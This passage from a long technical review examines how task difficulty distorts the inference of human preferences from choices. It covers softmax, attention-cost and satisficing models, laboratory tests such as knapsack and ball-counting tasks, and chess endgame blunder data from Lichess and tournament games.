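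Suppose instead that each neighbourhood is a pair of adjacent tilts. The model now penalises the person for answering differently in adjacent situations, and it penalises an abrupt switch at the vertical more than a gradual one. With four equally likely tilts (far left, slightly left, slightly right and far right), a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and θ and every $c_i$ equal to 1, the best policy is right 82% of the time on the slight tilts and 96% of the time on the large ones. A Shannon cost with the same average accuracy would give 89% on all four. Laboratory tests by Dean and Neligh favour the neighbourhood cost.

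### Comparing the models

The table compares how difficulty affects choice in each model. A confident mistake here means the person picks a worse option more often than a better one.

| Model | Does difficulty only flatten choice? | Options it favours | Confident mistakes? | What a learner needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision that varies with the task | Yes | None | No | Measured features of the task |
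| Noise attached to each option | Yes, with two options | With three or more, inferior options that are hard to judge | Only with three or more options | A measure of each option's complexity |
| Pull towards an expectation | No | Simple options among good ones, complicated options among poor ones | Yes | The person's expectations |
| Search that stops early | No | Options that look good in the first few steps | Yes | A model of the person's planning |
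| Attention with Shannon's cost | Yes, if the options look alike beforehand | Options that look promising beforehand | Yes, if first impressions mislead | The price of attention and the person's prior beliefs |
| Attention with neighbourhood costs | Yes, in the tilt experiment, most of all near the vertical | Options that look promising beforehand | Yes, if first impressions mislead | Also a list of which situations are easily confused |

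The models with varying precision and with option noise take the least computing to fit. Each adds a few coefficients to a standard model, and a computer can directly calculate the probability of any choice between two options. The pull towards an expectation takes little more computing, but the learner needs a source for the expectations, such as asking people what they think a typical policy is worth. If it estimates them from the same choices it uses to learn preferences, it may mistake a low expectation for a dislike.

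Attention with Shannon's cost takes about as much computation as the softmax rule when the options look alike beforehand. Otherwise, Matějka and McKay reduce the problem to finding one weight per option, which is still manageable. Neighbourhood costs usually call for numerical optimisation, and the modeller has to decide which situations count as neighbours. The answer is obvious for tilted images, which have a natural order, but much less so for insurance policies.

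Early stopping is the most demanding model to use. For each goal the person might have, the learner must simulate her search, work out what she would have chosen at each depth, and compare that with what she did. Programs that infer planning depths or budgets do this. The learner also needs her rough guesses about positions she didn't examine. But the model can explain a confident mistake without assuming that she wanted the worse outcome.

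### Too much freedom

A model in which precision can vary freely will fit almost anything. Choices determine only the product of precision and value gap, so a learner that can fit a separate β for every task can assign any positive value to the hard puzzle's prize. If it can also choose which box the participant was trying to open, it can explain any behaviour. The other families have the same problem if the modeller can set a new expectation, search depth or penalty on attention for each task.

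Theory can supply one restriction. In He and Natenzon's model, d must be a true distance, so the distance from a to c is at most the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. If a is worth more than b, and b more than c, the value gap between a and c is the sum of the other two gaps. The ratio of gap to distance for a and c therefore can't fall below the smaller of the other two ratios. If a person picks a over b 95% of the time, and b over c 95% of the time, she must pick a over c at least 95% of the time. A model with a free β for each pair would allow 51%.

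He and Natenzon prove that, for choices between pairs from a finite set, this condition is essentially all that the model implies. The condition becomes very strict as options are added. For three options that already have a consistent ranking, it allows four of the six possible orderings of the choice rates, and for five options it allows fewer than one in 17. It still allows patterns that constant noise excludes. He and Natenzon cite an experiment by Lea and Ryan in which female túngara frogs chose male call B over call A 63% of the time, A over C 84%, and B over C 69%. The softmax rule would require the last figure to be about 90%, while the distance model requires only that it exceed 63%. Differences in taste among the frogs could also have produced these numbers, as Si's work on pooled choices suggests.

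A second way to restrict the model is to measure difficulty separately. Enke and Shubatt first ask people which of two gambles has the higher average payout, a question with a known answer, and use the errors to predict difficulty from features of the gambles. They then set precision in ordinary choices to $\eta_0 + \eta_1/\text{difficulty}$, leaving only $\eta_0$ and $\eta_1$ to fit. This assumes that whatever makes an average payout hard to work out also makes it hard to tell which gamble one prefers. The assumption may be wrong, but it means that difficulty can't be adjusted to fit choices that the rest of the model predicts badly.

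A third restriction is to assume that several people share a goal. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, applies this to inverse reinforcement learning, with a β that varies across the states a person passes through. Everyone must have the same reward, but each person has their own pattern of errors. If everyone finds the same state difficult, though, a shared drop in precision still looks the same as a shared drop in reward. Lerner recovered the settings of simulated agents in a small grid world, but did not run the planned experiments with human data.

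Researchers can also report both how well a model fits and how much it rules out. Shubatt and Yang's model explains 70% of the predictable variation in choices between goods with several features, and over 90% in choices between gambles and between payments at different dates. For gambles and dated payments, it also rules out more than the leading alternatives do, so its fit there does not come from being able to match any pattern of choices.

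None of these restrictions guarantees that the noise is error. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) gave people the same pairs of gambles repeatedly and found that task difficulty did not explain why their answers changed. People switched more when the gambles' most noticeable features conflicted, and so did people who were drawn to high stakes. Manghi and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the randomness is deliberate. If a person likes to vary her choices, a model that attributes every inconsistency to lower precision will treat that preference as error.

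## Laboratory tasks with a known right answer

Economists and psychologists have used tasks with a known right answer to test whether people make more mistakes when the answer is harder to compute, perceive or remember. There is also a right answer to which of two gambles pays more on average, but people's choices between gambles depend partly on their taste for risk.

Some mistakes may come from saving effort, so it matters how long people work on the hard versions and whether they do better when paid more.

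### Problems that are hard to compute

In the knapsack problem, a person has a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and tries to pack as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit. No known method solves every large knapsack problem quickly. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave eight knapsack problems to 20 volunteers aged 18 to 30. Each person had two attempts at each problem, with up to four minutes per attempt. A screen showed the total weight and value as they added and removed items.

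Participants found the best combination in 37% of attempts. Someone who tried the same number of combinations at random would have found it about 10% of the time. The success rate ranged from under 3% on the hardest problem to 74% on the easiest.

To explain this variation, Murawski and Bossaerts borrowed a measure of difficulty from a computer algorithm. The algorithm builds on the greedy rule, which packs items in order of value per kilogram and skips any that no longer fit. Suppose the weight limit is 10 kilograms and the items are these:

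| Item | Weight (kg) | Value | Value per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 6 | 9 | 1.50 |
| Radio | 5 | 7 | 1.40 |
| Clock | 5 | 6 | 1.20 |
| Vase | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |

A packer who follows the greedy rule takes the lamp, has no room for the radio or the clock, and adds the vase, for a total of 12. The best combination is the radio and the clock, which are worth 13 together. A packer who starts with the radio and then follows the greedy rule will find it, because the lamp no longer fits and the clock comes next. Difficulty is the number of items the packer must get right by trial before the greedy rule can complete the best combination, so this problem has a difficulty of one. A problem with 12 items and a difficulty of three has 220 possible starting sets.

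Success fell as this number rose. The same was true in an earlier experiment with 124 people and the same eight problems. Participants also seemed to begin with the greedy rule, since the first few items they chose tended to have the most value for their weight.

This is weaker evidence against constant noise than it looks, because the value gap varied between problems. Murawski and Bossaerts paid participants in proportion to the value they packed, up to $4 per attempt. The average knapsack was worth 97.4% of the best one, so a typical shortfall cost about ten cents. On problems where fewer people found the best combination, participants' knapsacks were closer to it in value. Someone who followed the softmax rule would also miss the best combination more often if many other combinations were nearly as good. There were also many options, with an average of 1,381 ways to fill the knapsack.

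Participants seldom reconsidered wrong items they had packed early on. When they did take out a wrong item, it was usually one they had added recently. The first full knapsack a person put together strongly predicted how far her final one would be from the best. In the example above, someone who packs the lamp first and never removes it cannot do better than 12. A preference learner that watched her without knowing what the items were worth might conclude that she particularly wanted the lamp.

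Later experiments in Melbourne avoided the problem with the value gap by asking yes-or-no questions. In one, participants saw six items and had to say whether any combination within the weight limit reached a target value. Because every question had two possible answers and a right answer always earned 70 Australian cents, a constant-noise model predicts the same error rate on every question.

How hard such a question is depends on how near the target lies to the best value anyone could pack:

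$$\text{distance} = \frac{|\text{target} - \text{best possible value}|}{\text{total value of all the items}}$$

The four items in the table have a total value of 25, and the best possible knapsack is worth 13. A target of 8 is easy, with a distance of 0.20, because the lamp alone is enough. A target of 20 is also easy, with a distance of 0.28, because the person could leave out at most the vase, and the other three items weigh 16 kilograms, more than the knapsack can hold. Targets near 13 are harder. At 13 the distance is zero, and the person has to find the only combination that works. At 14 the distance is 0.04, and she has to make sure that no combination works.

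Calculating the distance requires solving the problem first. The experimenters also used a rougher measure that needs only the weight limit as a share of the total weight and the target as a share of the total value. In randomly generated problems, low targets can almost always be reached and high ones almost never can. In a narrow band between them, about half the targets can be reached, and computers take longest to solve these problems. The knapsack questions had weight limits of 40–45% of the total weight, which put the band at targets of 60–65% of the total value.

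The experimenters could classify every question by difficulty before anyone answered it, so this measure does not depend on people's mistakes. If a modeller instead defined hard problems as those that people get wrong, people would make more mistakes on hard problems by definition.

Two other experiments used the same idea with the travelling-salesperson and satisfiability problems. In the first, 23 people saw maps of 20 cities and had to say whether a route through all of them could be shorter than a given length. In the second, another 24 people saw a set of light bulbs and had to say whether five on/off variables could be set so that every bulb lit up. Each bulb needed at least one of three particular settings to light up.

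People were less accurate on the hard questions for all three problems. Half the questions in each experiment were hard, and average accuracy was 83% for knapsacks, 85% for routes and 87% for bulbs. These averages and the estimated effects of difficulty imply that accuracy on easy and hard questions was roughly 92% and 75% for knapsacks, 96% and 74% for routes, and 95% and 79% for bulbs. A learner that assumed constant noise would infer that people wanted the right answer only a third to a half as much on the hard questions as on the easy ones, although both paid the same.

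Participants also worked harder on the difficult questions. In the route and bulb experiments, where they could answer as soon as they liked, they spent about 5 seconds longer on hard routes (out of a maximum of 40) and 16 seconds longer on hard bulb problems (out of 110), and they clicked more. If they had cared less about the hard questions, they would probably have given up on them sooner. They still may not have tried as hard as they could, since they often stopped before time ran out. But in the knapsack experiment, where everyone had to spend the same 25 seconds, difficulty also reduced accuracy.

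The distance measure explained 74% of the variation in accuracy between route questions and 47% between knapsack questions, but only 17% between bulb questions. One reason is that every bulb problem with a solution has a distance of zero, so the measure can't separate the easy ones from the hard ones. People were also more likely to be wrong about bulb problems that had a solution than about those that had none, as one would expect if they looked for a solution, failed to find it and answered no. Noise that favoured each answer equally would not produce this pattern.

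### Displays that are hard to read

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) reports an experiment closely resembling the tilted-image example in the discussion of attention costs. Twenty-three students saw screens of 100 red and blue balls and were asked, in effect, whether more than 50 were red. The number of red balls was between 47 and 54 in one version, and between 41 and 60 in the version with the widest range. If the experimenters drew a question for payment, a right answer to it earned $10, regardless of how many balls were red.

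Participants made more mistakes when the number of red balls was close to 50. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points for each additional ball of the more common colour. If only payoffs mattered, people would treat a screen with 51 red balls the same as one with 60. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* cites the experiment as a rejection of that idea. This finding is one of the results that led Dean and Neligh to favour the neighbourhood cost in the published version of their work (2023).

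However, there was no time limit, and anyone could have counted the balls, though very few people did. The experimenters paid for only one question out of about 200, so a right answer was worth about five cents on average. For someone who was already 60% sure, counting a hundred balls would have added only two cents to that average. People had little to gain by finishing early, since everyone had to stay until the last person was done, but counting is tedious. Many of these mistakes may therefore reflect a reasonable preference for guessing. Even so, a learner would be wrong to treat them as evidence of how much people wanted the prize, because nobody wanted the $10 less when the screen was nearly even.

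Dean and Neligh also ran the opposite experiment, varying the reward while keeping the difficulty of the display fixed. The screen had either 49 or 51 red balls, and 52 people had to say which. A right answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, each worth a 1% chance of winning $40. Raising the reward from 5 points to 95 increased accuracy only from 67% to 75%.

Under the softmax rule, 67% accuracy means the log-odds of a right answer are 0.71. Multiplying the reward by 19 should also multiply the log-odds by 19, giving fewer than one error in half a million choices. Even if one choice in ten were random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed for their raters, the error rate would be only 5%, but the actual rate was 25%. A learner that used one β throughout would estimate that 95 points were worth only about one and a half times as much as 5.

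The same numbers count against the attention model with Shannon's cost, which reduces to the softmax rule in this task. Dean and Neligh also compared each person's accuracy at different rewards. Accuracy rose significantly less than the Shannon model predicted in 66 of 221 comparisons, and significantly more in only 8. These comparisons are useful because averages could exaggerate the model's failure when people vary widely, as they did here. Some were close to guessing at every reward, and others were nearly perfect even for 5 points.

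The small improvement still shows that some of the errors came from saving effort. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) tested this formally in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*. If a person's perception has a fixed limit and she always makes the best use of it, she could never earn more at a low reward by paying attention the way she does at a high one, because she would already be doing so if it earned more. In the ball task, participants earned about 3.3 points per question when a right answer paid 5. They would have earned about 0.2 points more if they had been as accurate as they were when it paid 40. A fixed limit therefore does not explain the results of this task, or of tasks where people had to count balls or say which shape appeared most often.

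When people judged the size of an angle, a higher reward often brought no improvement, perhaps because they had reached the limit of what they could see, or because the rewards were too small to make more effort worthwhile. Errors that persist at a higher reward don't necessarily reflect preferences. For example, someone who misjudges an angle for $20 as well as for $10 still doesn't want the wrong answer.

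Another experiment by Dean and Neligh produced a pattern that no value of β can match. The screen again had 49 or 51 red balls, and 28 people chose between a safe option, which always paid 50 points, and a risky one. Depending on the version, the risky option paid 52 or 55 points if there were 51 red balls and 30 or 40 points if there were 49. Because counting could gain them so little, most people took the safe option. When there were 51 red balls, the risky option was better, but participants chose it only 28% of the time.

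The experimenters then added a third option, which paid 100 points if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51. This increased the reward for finding out which option was right, so it was now worth looking carefully. When people looked and saw that there were 51, they knew that the new option was useless and the risky one was best, and they chose the risky one 56% of the time. Under the softmax rule, adding an option can only make each of the others less likely to be chosen. A learner that relied on the rule would have to conclude that the risky option had become more attractive, although its payoffs had not changed.

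When the evidence arrives in pieces, people also have to combine what they have seen. *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) investigates where in this process errors arise. Participants saw sequences of 2 to 16 striped patterns, called cards, at about three per second. All the cards in a sequence came from the same deck, one of two or three. Each deck favoured a different tilt, but the tilts varied so much that a single card revealed little about its deck. At the end of the sequence, participants said which deck the cards had come from.

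A participant might misperceive a card, make a mistake in combining it with the others, or press the wrong key at the end. Noise at the end should be just as large after 2 cards as after 16. Noise in seeing or combining should build up, because each card adds some. If the total evidence for the right deck is E, the cards number n, and each adds independent noise with a standard deviation of s, then

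$$P(\text{right}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{E}{s\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

With E = 2 and s = 0.5, a person who gets her evidence in 4 steps will be right 98% of the time, but 84% of the time if the same evidence comes in 16 steps. In the experiment, accuracy rose with the number of cards because each card also added evidence, but it stayed well below a perfect reasoner's.

The variability in people's choices grew almost in proportion to the number of cards, so noise at the moment of choosing could not be the main cause. Misperception could not be the main cause either. For it to explain all the errors, participants would have had to confuse tilts that differed by about 19 degrees with two decks and 23 degrees with three, although the cards looked the same in both cases. In a second experiment, Drugowitsch and colleagues sometimes asked about the last card alone, and found that participants could distinguish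 tilts that differed by about 2.4 degrees.

In a model with all three kinds of noise, noise in combining the evidence accounted for 89% of the variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second. Noise at the moment of choosing accounted for about 5% and 3%. Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart later used a similar task in *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*. People were right 77% of the time, whereas perfect reasoning from the same imperfect perceptions would have been right 87% of the time.

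Modellers often interpret the randomness in the softmax rule as noise in the final choice. If the noise instead comes from the calculation, longer calculations will contain more of it, and a β estimated on short problems will be too high for long ones.

*Noise in Cognition* raises the possibility that people were following a fixed but faulty rule, which could look like noise to anyone who did not know it. In a third experiment, Drugowitsch and colleagues showed participants every sequence twice, some time apart, without telling them. Someone following a fixed rule should give the same answer both times, even if it is wrong, while noise would often make the answers differ. By this test, about a third of the excess errors were systematic.

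The systematic part included giving too much weight to the most recent cards and to those with nearly vertical or horizontal tilts. The split may be different for slower decisions, because the sixteen cards go by in about five seconds, which leaves no time to check a calculation or start again.

### Answers that are hard to remember

The extra weight on recent cards suggests that participants were losing some of the earlier evidence. Forgetting has a larger role when people have to learn the right answers from experience. In *How much of reinforcement learning is working memory, not reinforcement learning?*, Collins and Frank (2012) had people learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture in a block of two to six pictures. The right key for a picture stayed the same throughout the block and the feedback was truthful, so pressing it once gave a person all the information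 she needed about that picture.

People learned more slowly when a block had more pictures, even when they had seen each picture the same number of times. They were also more likely to make a mistake if a picture had not appeared for a while. Neither the number of other pictures nor the delay changes which key is right or how much the person wants to press it.

A standard learning model has no place for either effect. It stores a value Q for each key with each picture and updates it after each reward r:

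$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(r - Q)$$

The learning rate α sets how far one reward moves the value, and the person then chooses by the softmax rule. Collins and Frank added a working memory that learns at once but holds only a few pictures and fades with time. In a simple version of their model, the chance of a right answer is

$$P = w\,P_{\text{memory}} + (1-w)\,P_{\text{slow}}, \qquad w = \rho \min(1, K/n)$$

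Here K is the number of pictures working memory can hold, n is the number in the block, and ρ is how much the person relies on working memory when all n pictures fit. $P_{\text{slow}}$ is the chance of a right answer from gradual learning alone.

Suppose someone can hold three pictures in memory, ρ is 0.9, and her memory is always right about the pictures it holds. After one success with a picture, she would get it right half the time from gradual learning alone. In a block of two pictures, she will be right 95% of the time. In a block of six, w falls to 0.45 and she will be right about 73% of the time.

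The larger block only put more strain on her memory, but a modeller who leaves out working memory has to explain the difference in success rates some other way. After one reward of 1, the standard model gives the right key a value of α, the learning rate, and the other two keys a value of zero. To match the two success rates, β times α must be 3.6 in the small block and 1.7 in the large one. If β is 4 in both, the learning rate appears to fall from 0.91 to 0.42. If the learning rate is 0.5 in both, β appears to fall from 7.3 to 3.3. If the modeller holds both fixed, the reward appears to lose more than half its value.

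A longer record helps separate these explanations, since slow learning delays success while low precision causes mistakes even at the end. But Collins and Frank found that the standard model missed part of the pattern even with separate settings for each number of pictures. Those settings cannot explain why the same person does worse on a picture that last appeared ten trials ago than on one she has just seen.

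The mistake can affect conclusions about groups of people. Patients with schizophrenia often do badly on tasks in which they learn from rewards, which could mean that rewards affect them less. Collins and colleagues (2014), in *Working memory contributions to reinforcement learning impairments in schizophrenia*, gave the picture task to 49 patients and 36 healthy people. The patients did worse overall, but differences in working memory accounted for the whole deficit, and their gradual learning from reward seemed intact. Researchers using a model without working memory could have attributed the deficit to a weaker response to reward.

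Errors during learning can also be a poor guide to what people will do later. In *The Tortoise and the Hare*, Collins (2018) retested people after a delay, when they could no longer rely on working memory. They remembered the answers from the large blocks better than those from the small blocks, although the small ones had been easier to learn. Someone who judged the strength of their preferences by their early accuracy would have predicted the reverse.

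Collins has since questioned whether the gradual part of the process learns values. In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning* (2025), she reanalysed seven data sets from tasks of this kind. The best explanation combined working memory with a slower, habit-like process, in which making a response to a picture strengthens the link between them even if the response was wrong. If this is right, a person may repeat a mistake just because she has made it before. A preference learner that assumes people repeat what has rewarded them would then treat the repetition as evidence that she values the response.

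The experimenters largely chose how big these effects would be. In the Melbourne experiments, they used pilot tests to set problem sizes and time limits, aiming for people to get about 85% of the answers right. Someone choosing a pension might take a month over it, ask a friend who understands pensions, or put off the decision. She probably cares more about the result than a volunteer cares about 70 cents. Her errors might be rarer than those in the laboratory, or more common if pensions are harder to understand than knapsack problems. An experiment in which someone else sets the goal cannot show which.

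## Chess endgames

Chess players choose to play and usually want to win, whereas laboratory volunteers work towards a goal set by an experimenter. Websites record every move of millions of chess games. Computers have solved practically all endgames with six or fewer pieces on the board, counting kings and pawns, so an observer can look up whether each legal move wins, draws or loses if both sides play perfectly afterwards.

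The solutions come in databases called tablebases, which programs build by working backwards from checkmate. A program first lists every position in which the player to move is checkmated. Any position from which the opponent can reach one of these is a win in one move. If all of a player's moves lead to positions marked as wins for the opponent, the position is a loss. The program repeats these steps until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws.

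*Complexity and Choice* (2022), an early version of Salant and Spenkuch's work on satisficing, gives the solution for a position in which White has 23 legal moves. Three win, forcing checkmate in 19, 21 and 47 moves, counting both players' moves. Ten draw and ten lose.

For positions with more pieces, researchers have to rely on chess engines, which play far better than any person but can only estimate who is winning. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, point out that an engine may rate one move above another when both lead to the same result, so it's hard to call the lower-rated move an error. An engine's estimate also leaves out how hard a position is for people. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, studied 1,661 opening positions that a strong engine rates as equal. In a typical position, human results still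 leaned about two percentage points towards one side, and they leaned the same way in games between a separate set of accounts. The side that did worse also thought for longer. Park leaves the cause open, since people who choose an opening may know it unusually well.

### Counting the ways to go wrong

Anderson and colleagues studied 24.6 million endgame decisions from amateur games on a free chess server and 880,000 from tournaments between the world's strongest players. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They left out positions that were already lost because no move can make them worse.

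The study's main measure of difficulty is blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders. This is also the probability that someone moving at random would blunder. In a position with 23 legal moves, 20 of which are blunders, it is 20/23, or about 0.87.

Blunder potential had a larger effect than skill on how often players blundered. Chess ratings summarise past results, and a player rated 600 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about 97% against them. Yet amateurs rated 1800 blundered more often than amateurs rated 1200 when the stronger players' positions had a blunder potential 0.2 higher. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

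These comparisons seem to show that difficulty causes errors whatever the player wants. But a constant-noise model predicts much the same thing. Anderson and colleagues found that a simple formula roughly fits the blunder rates:

$$P(\text{blunder}) = \frac{b}{c(n-b)+b}$$

Here c is how many times more likely a player is to pick a given sound move than a given blunder. The best-fitting c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players.

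This is the softmax rule with two levels of value. Suppose every sound move is worth the same to the player, every blunder is worth the same lower amount, and the gap between them is fixed. The softmax rule then gives each sound move exp(β × gap) times the probability of each blunder. There are n − b sound moves and b blunders, so adding up their probabilities gives the formula, with

$$c = \exp(\beta \times \text{gap})$$

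A c of 15 means that β × gap is 2.7, and a c of 100 means that it is 4.6. If amateurs and top players value a win equally, the top players' precision is 1.7 times as high. Neither number changes with the position, but the predicted blunder rate rises steeply as bad moves crowd out good ones:

| Blunder potential | Blunder rate at c = 15 | Blunder rate at c = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6% | 0.2% |
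| 0.4 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.6 | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 21% | 3.8% |

Difficulty also explains the comparison between players rated 2700 and 1200. On their respective curves, the top players blunder 8% of the time at a blunder potential of 0.9, while the amateurs blunder 3% of the time at 0.3.

The result about 600 rating points limits how much precision varies between players, but it gives no reason to think that any player's precision falls in harder positions. Under the formula, the odds of a blunder are b/(n − b) divided by c. When blunder potential rises from 0.4 to 0.6, b/(n − b) grows by a factor of 2.25. For this to outweigh 600 rating points, the stronger players' c must be less than 2.25 times the weaker players'.

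Two findings in the early version of Salant and Spenkuch's work fit a softmax rule as well. Players with a winning position gave up the win 0.8 percentage points more often when the position had an extra drawing move, but only 0.2 points more often when it had an extra losing move. The softmax rule predicts this order because a draw is closer in value to a win than a loss is. When positions had more legal moves but the same proportions of winning, drawing and losing ones, players did not make more mistakes. The formula predicts this too, since it depends only on the ratio of b to n.

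### What constant noise cannot explain

Anderson and colleagues also tested how well a program could predict blunders in 600,000 amateur decisions, half of them blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 73% of the time using blunder potential alone, 55% using ratings alone, and 53% using only the time left on the clock. With full information about difficulty it reached 75%, and adding ratings or time did not improve on that. The high accuracy from blunder potential alone is again compatible with constant noise.

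Stronger evidence comes from a second test, which compared only positions with the same n and the same b, so blunder potential was held constant. According to the formula, equally precise players should blunder equally often in all of these positions. But when the program was given the number of good and bad replies the opponent would have one move later, its predictions of whether a player would blunder were right 70% of the time on average. Adding ratings and the clock raised this only to 71%.

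Differences in the value gap might explain some of that success. A player who turns a win into a draw gives up half a point, and one who turns it into a loss gives up a whole point, so the stakes can differ between positions with the same counts. A blunder also does less harm if the opponent will probably fail to punish it. In positions with only one sound move, players blundered more when the opponent had many ways to go wrong afterwards. Anderson and colleagues suggest that such blunders are harder to recognise, but a constant-noise player who counted on the opponent's mistakes would behave the same way. In positions with only one blunder, however, players avoided it more often when it was hard to punish. Neither explanation predicts this, and Anderson and colleagues leave it as an open question.

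Some endgames occurred thousands of times in the amateur games, so Anderson and colleagues could compare players who faced the same position. In several common positions, rating made almost no difference to the blunder rate. In several others, which they call skill-anomalous, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

A model that gives each person a single precision cannot explain why stronger players blunder more often than weaker ones in some positions. If strong players are more precise and want the win just as much, they should blunder less in every position. Lowering everyone's precision by the same factor in hard positions would not help, because the strong players would still blunder less. One possible explanation is that stronger players have learned a rule of thumb that usually works but fails in these positions.

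*Maia-2* (2024) illustrates the opposite assumption. It presents a program that predicts the moves of players at different ratings, and it treats steady improvement with rating as a sign that the predictions are coherent. In one mate-in-one puzzle, the predicted chance of the right move rises from 22% for players rated 1100 to 45% for those rated 1900. A program that always predicted such improvement would be wrong in skill-anomalous positions.

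Setting a trap for the opponent does not explain why stronger players blunder more in the skill-anomalous positions. In each example, the player to move had a forced win and could not lose whatever happened, so giving up the win could gain nothing. But Anderson and colleagues plotted these blunder rates against rating alone, so if stronger players tended to reach the positions with less time left, time pressure could explain part of the pattern.

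The time players spent on a move also points to difficulty. Those who thought longer blundered more often, even in the same position, though the thinking presumably didn't cause the blunders. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) cites work by Russek and colleagues showing that chess players spend more time where further calculation is worth more. A long think is therefore often a sign that the player hasn't found the answer. Long thinks before blunders are also hard to reconcile with the idea that people who blunder care less about the result.

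### Wins that are hard to see

In a 2026 study in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Salant and Spenkuch measured the difficulty of each move separately. They used about 227 million decisions by some 237,000 experienced players on Lichess, a free chess website. Every position offered at least one winning move and at least one that did not win. Players chose a move that did not win 6% of the time, about a quarter as often as they would have by moving at random. They went on to win 31% of games after such a mistake, compared with 74% after a winning move.

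The first measure of a move's difficulty is its depth to mate, the number of moves by both sides until checkmate if the winner forces it as quickly as possible and the loser delays it as long as possible. The second is its width, the number of replies the opponent will have. Both are rough guides to how much a player must calculate to see what the move leads to.

Mistakes became more common as the shallowest winning move got deeper, even among positions with the same numbers of winning, drawing and losing moves. If players care only about the result, a constant-noise model predicts no difference between these positions, because they have the same value gaps and number of options. Players were also 14 percentage points less likely to choose a winning move when it was one standard deviation (about 18 moves) deeper. They chose losing moves more often when those moves were deep.

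To check that depth and width make moves harder to judge, Salant and Spenkuch ran an online experiment with 3,966 chess players. Each saw up to 25 endgames with one move highlighted and had between 5 and 45 seconds to say whether it would win, draw or lose. Every correct answer earned one ticket in a raffle for gift certificates, so the reward did not depend on the move's difficulty. Participants did not have to choose a move, so it did not matter which one they would have liked to play.

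Participants were wrong about 37% of the moves. The error rate rose by 0.6 percentage points for each additional move of depth. It rose by about 1.1 points in comparisons between two moves of the same piece on the same board, so the effect doesn't come from some boards being more confusing than others. Width had a weaker effect, and among Lichess users it had no clear effect once depth was held fixed.

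A player might avoid deep wins simply because she likes to win quickly. A win in five moves would then be worth more to her than a win in fifty, and the softmax rule could explain why she prefers it. The rule could also explain why she makes more mistakes when all the wins are slow, since slow wins would be closer in value to a draw.

Salant and Spenkuch answer this in two ways. First, they find the same pattern in positions where every winning move is at least 50 moves deep, where few people could tell a 50-move win from a 60-move one. Second, they compare winning moves of equal depth but different width. Wider moves led to slightly shorter games, because they gave the opponent more replies and so more chances to pick one that hastened the end. Players who wanted to finish quickly should therefore have preferred wider moves, but each additional reply made players about a third of a percentage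 point less likely to choose the move. The second answer would be stronger if the experiment had shown more clearly that width makes moves hard to judge.

She might also avoid a long win because she expects to make a mistake on the way. In that case she has judged the move correctly and rated it lower because of the risk. This explanation is harder to rule out, because a wide move might both end the game sooner and give her more chances to go wrong. A preference learner would still be wrong to infer that she cared less about winning.

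### Taking the first good move

The Lichess records are also relevant to how people choose once they have formed an impression of each move. A maximizer estimates the value of the moves she considers and picks the one with the highest estimate. A satisficer examines moves one at a time and takes the first that seems good enough. The economist Herbert Simon, who developed the idea of satisficing in the 1950s, observed that a chess player who finds a forced checkmate usually plays it without looking for another.

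Salant and Spenkuch found a way to distinguish the two. Suppose a player chooses only among three winning moves, each worth 1. If all three are equally easy to judge, she picks each a third of the time. Now suppose one becomes much harder to judge, and the standard deviation of her error about its value rises from 0.2 to 1.

A maximizer will now choose the hard move more often, because she sometimes overrates it so badly that it looks better than both easy moves. When she underrates it, she picks an easy move, as she often would have anyway. With normally distributed errors, she chooses the hard move 46% of the time and each easy move 27%.

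A satisficer accepts any move that she rates above 0.5. Overrating the hard move doesn't affect her choice, because it was already good enough. But 31% of the time when she examines it, she underrates it enough to reject it and moves on to the others. If she examines the moves in random order, she chooses the hard one 23% of the time and each easy one 38% of the time.

So making one winning move harder should make players choose other winning moves less often if they maximize, and more often if they satisfice. The prediction for maximizers also holds if they pick the best move from a random selection.

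A model with one noise level for the whole position predicts neither pattern. If β is the same for every move, moves of equal value always have equal probabilities, however much they differ in depth. Making one of them harder might lower β, but that would change all their probabilities equally. If a position has five winning moves and five losing ones, no value of β can make one winning move less popular and the other four more popular. When β × gap drops from 3 to 2, for example, the probability of each winning move falls from 19.1% to 17.6%, and the losing moves gain the difference.

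When one winning move was deeper, players in the Lichess games chose the other winning moves more often. The same happened when one winning move was wider, holding depth fixed. The result held in positions with ten or fewer legal moves, in positions where every winning move was hard, and in slow games, where each player could expect at least 25 minutes of thinking time. To check whether a minority of players produced the result, Salant and Spenkuch repeated the test for each of the 61,337 players with at least a thousand decisions in their sample. They could reject the hypothesis of maximizing for more than 80% of these players.

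This is strong evidence against both kinds of unbiased noise, whether it is added to the whole position or to each option before the player picks the highest estimate. It is weaker evidence for satisficing, because the test assumes that difficulty spreads out a player's estimates without shifting their average. A player who relies more on her expectations when a move is hard to read would break that assumption. Suppose she expects a typical move to be worth 0.7. If she gives her reading a weight of 0.9 for an easy win and 0.3 for a hard one, her estimates average 0.97 and 0.79. She would then neglect the hard win for the easy ones even though she always picks the highest estimate.

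Chess may also make satisficing look more common than it is elsewhere. All winning moves lead to the same result, so a player who has found one gains at most a quicker finish by looking further. Someone choosing an insurance policy has a reason to keep looking, because taking the first acceptable offer could cost her money.

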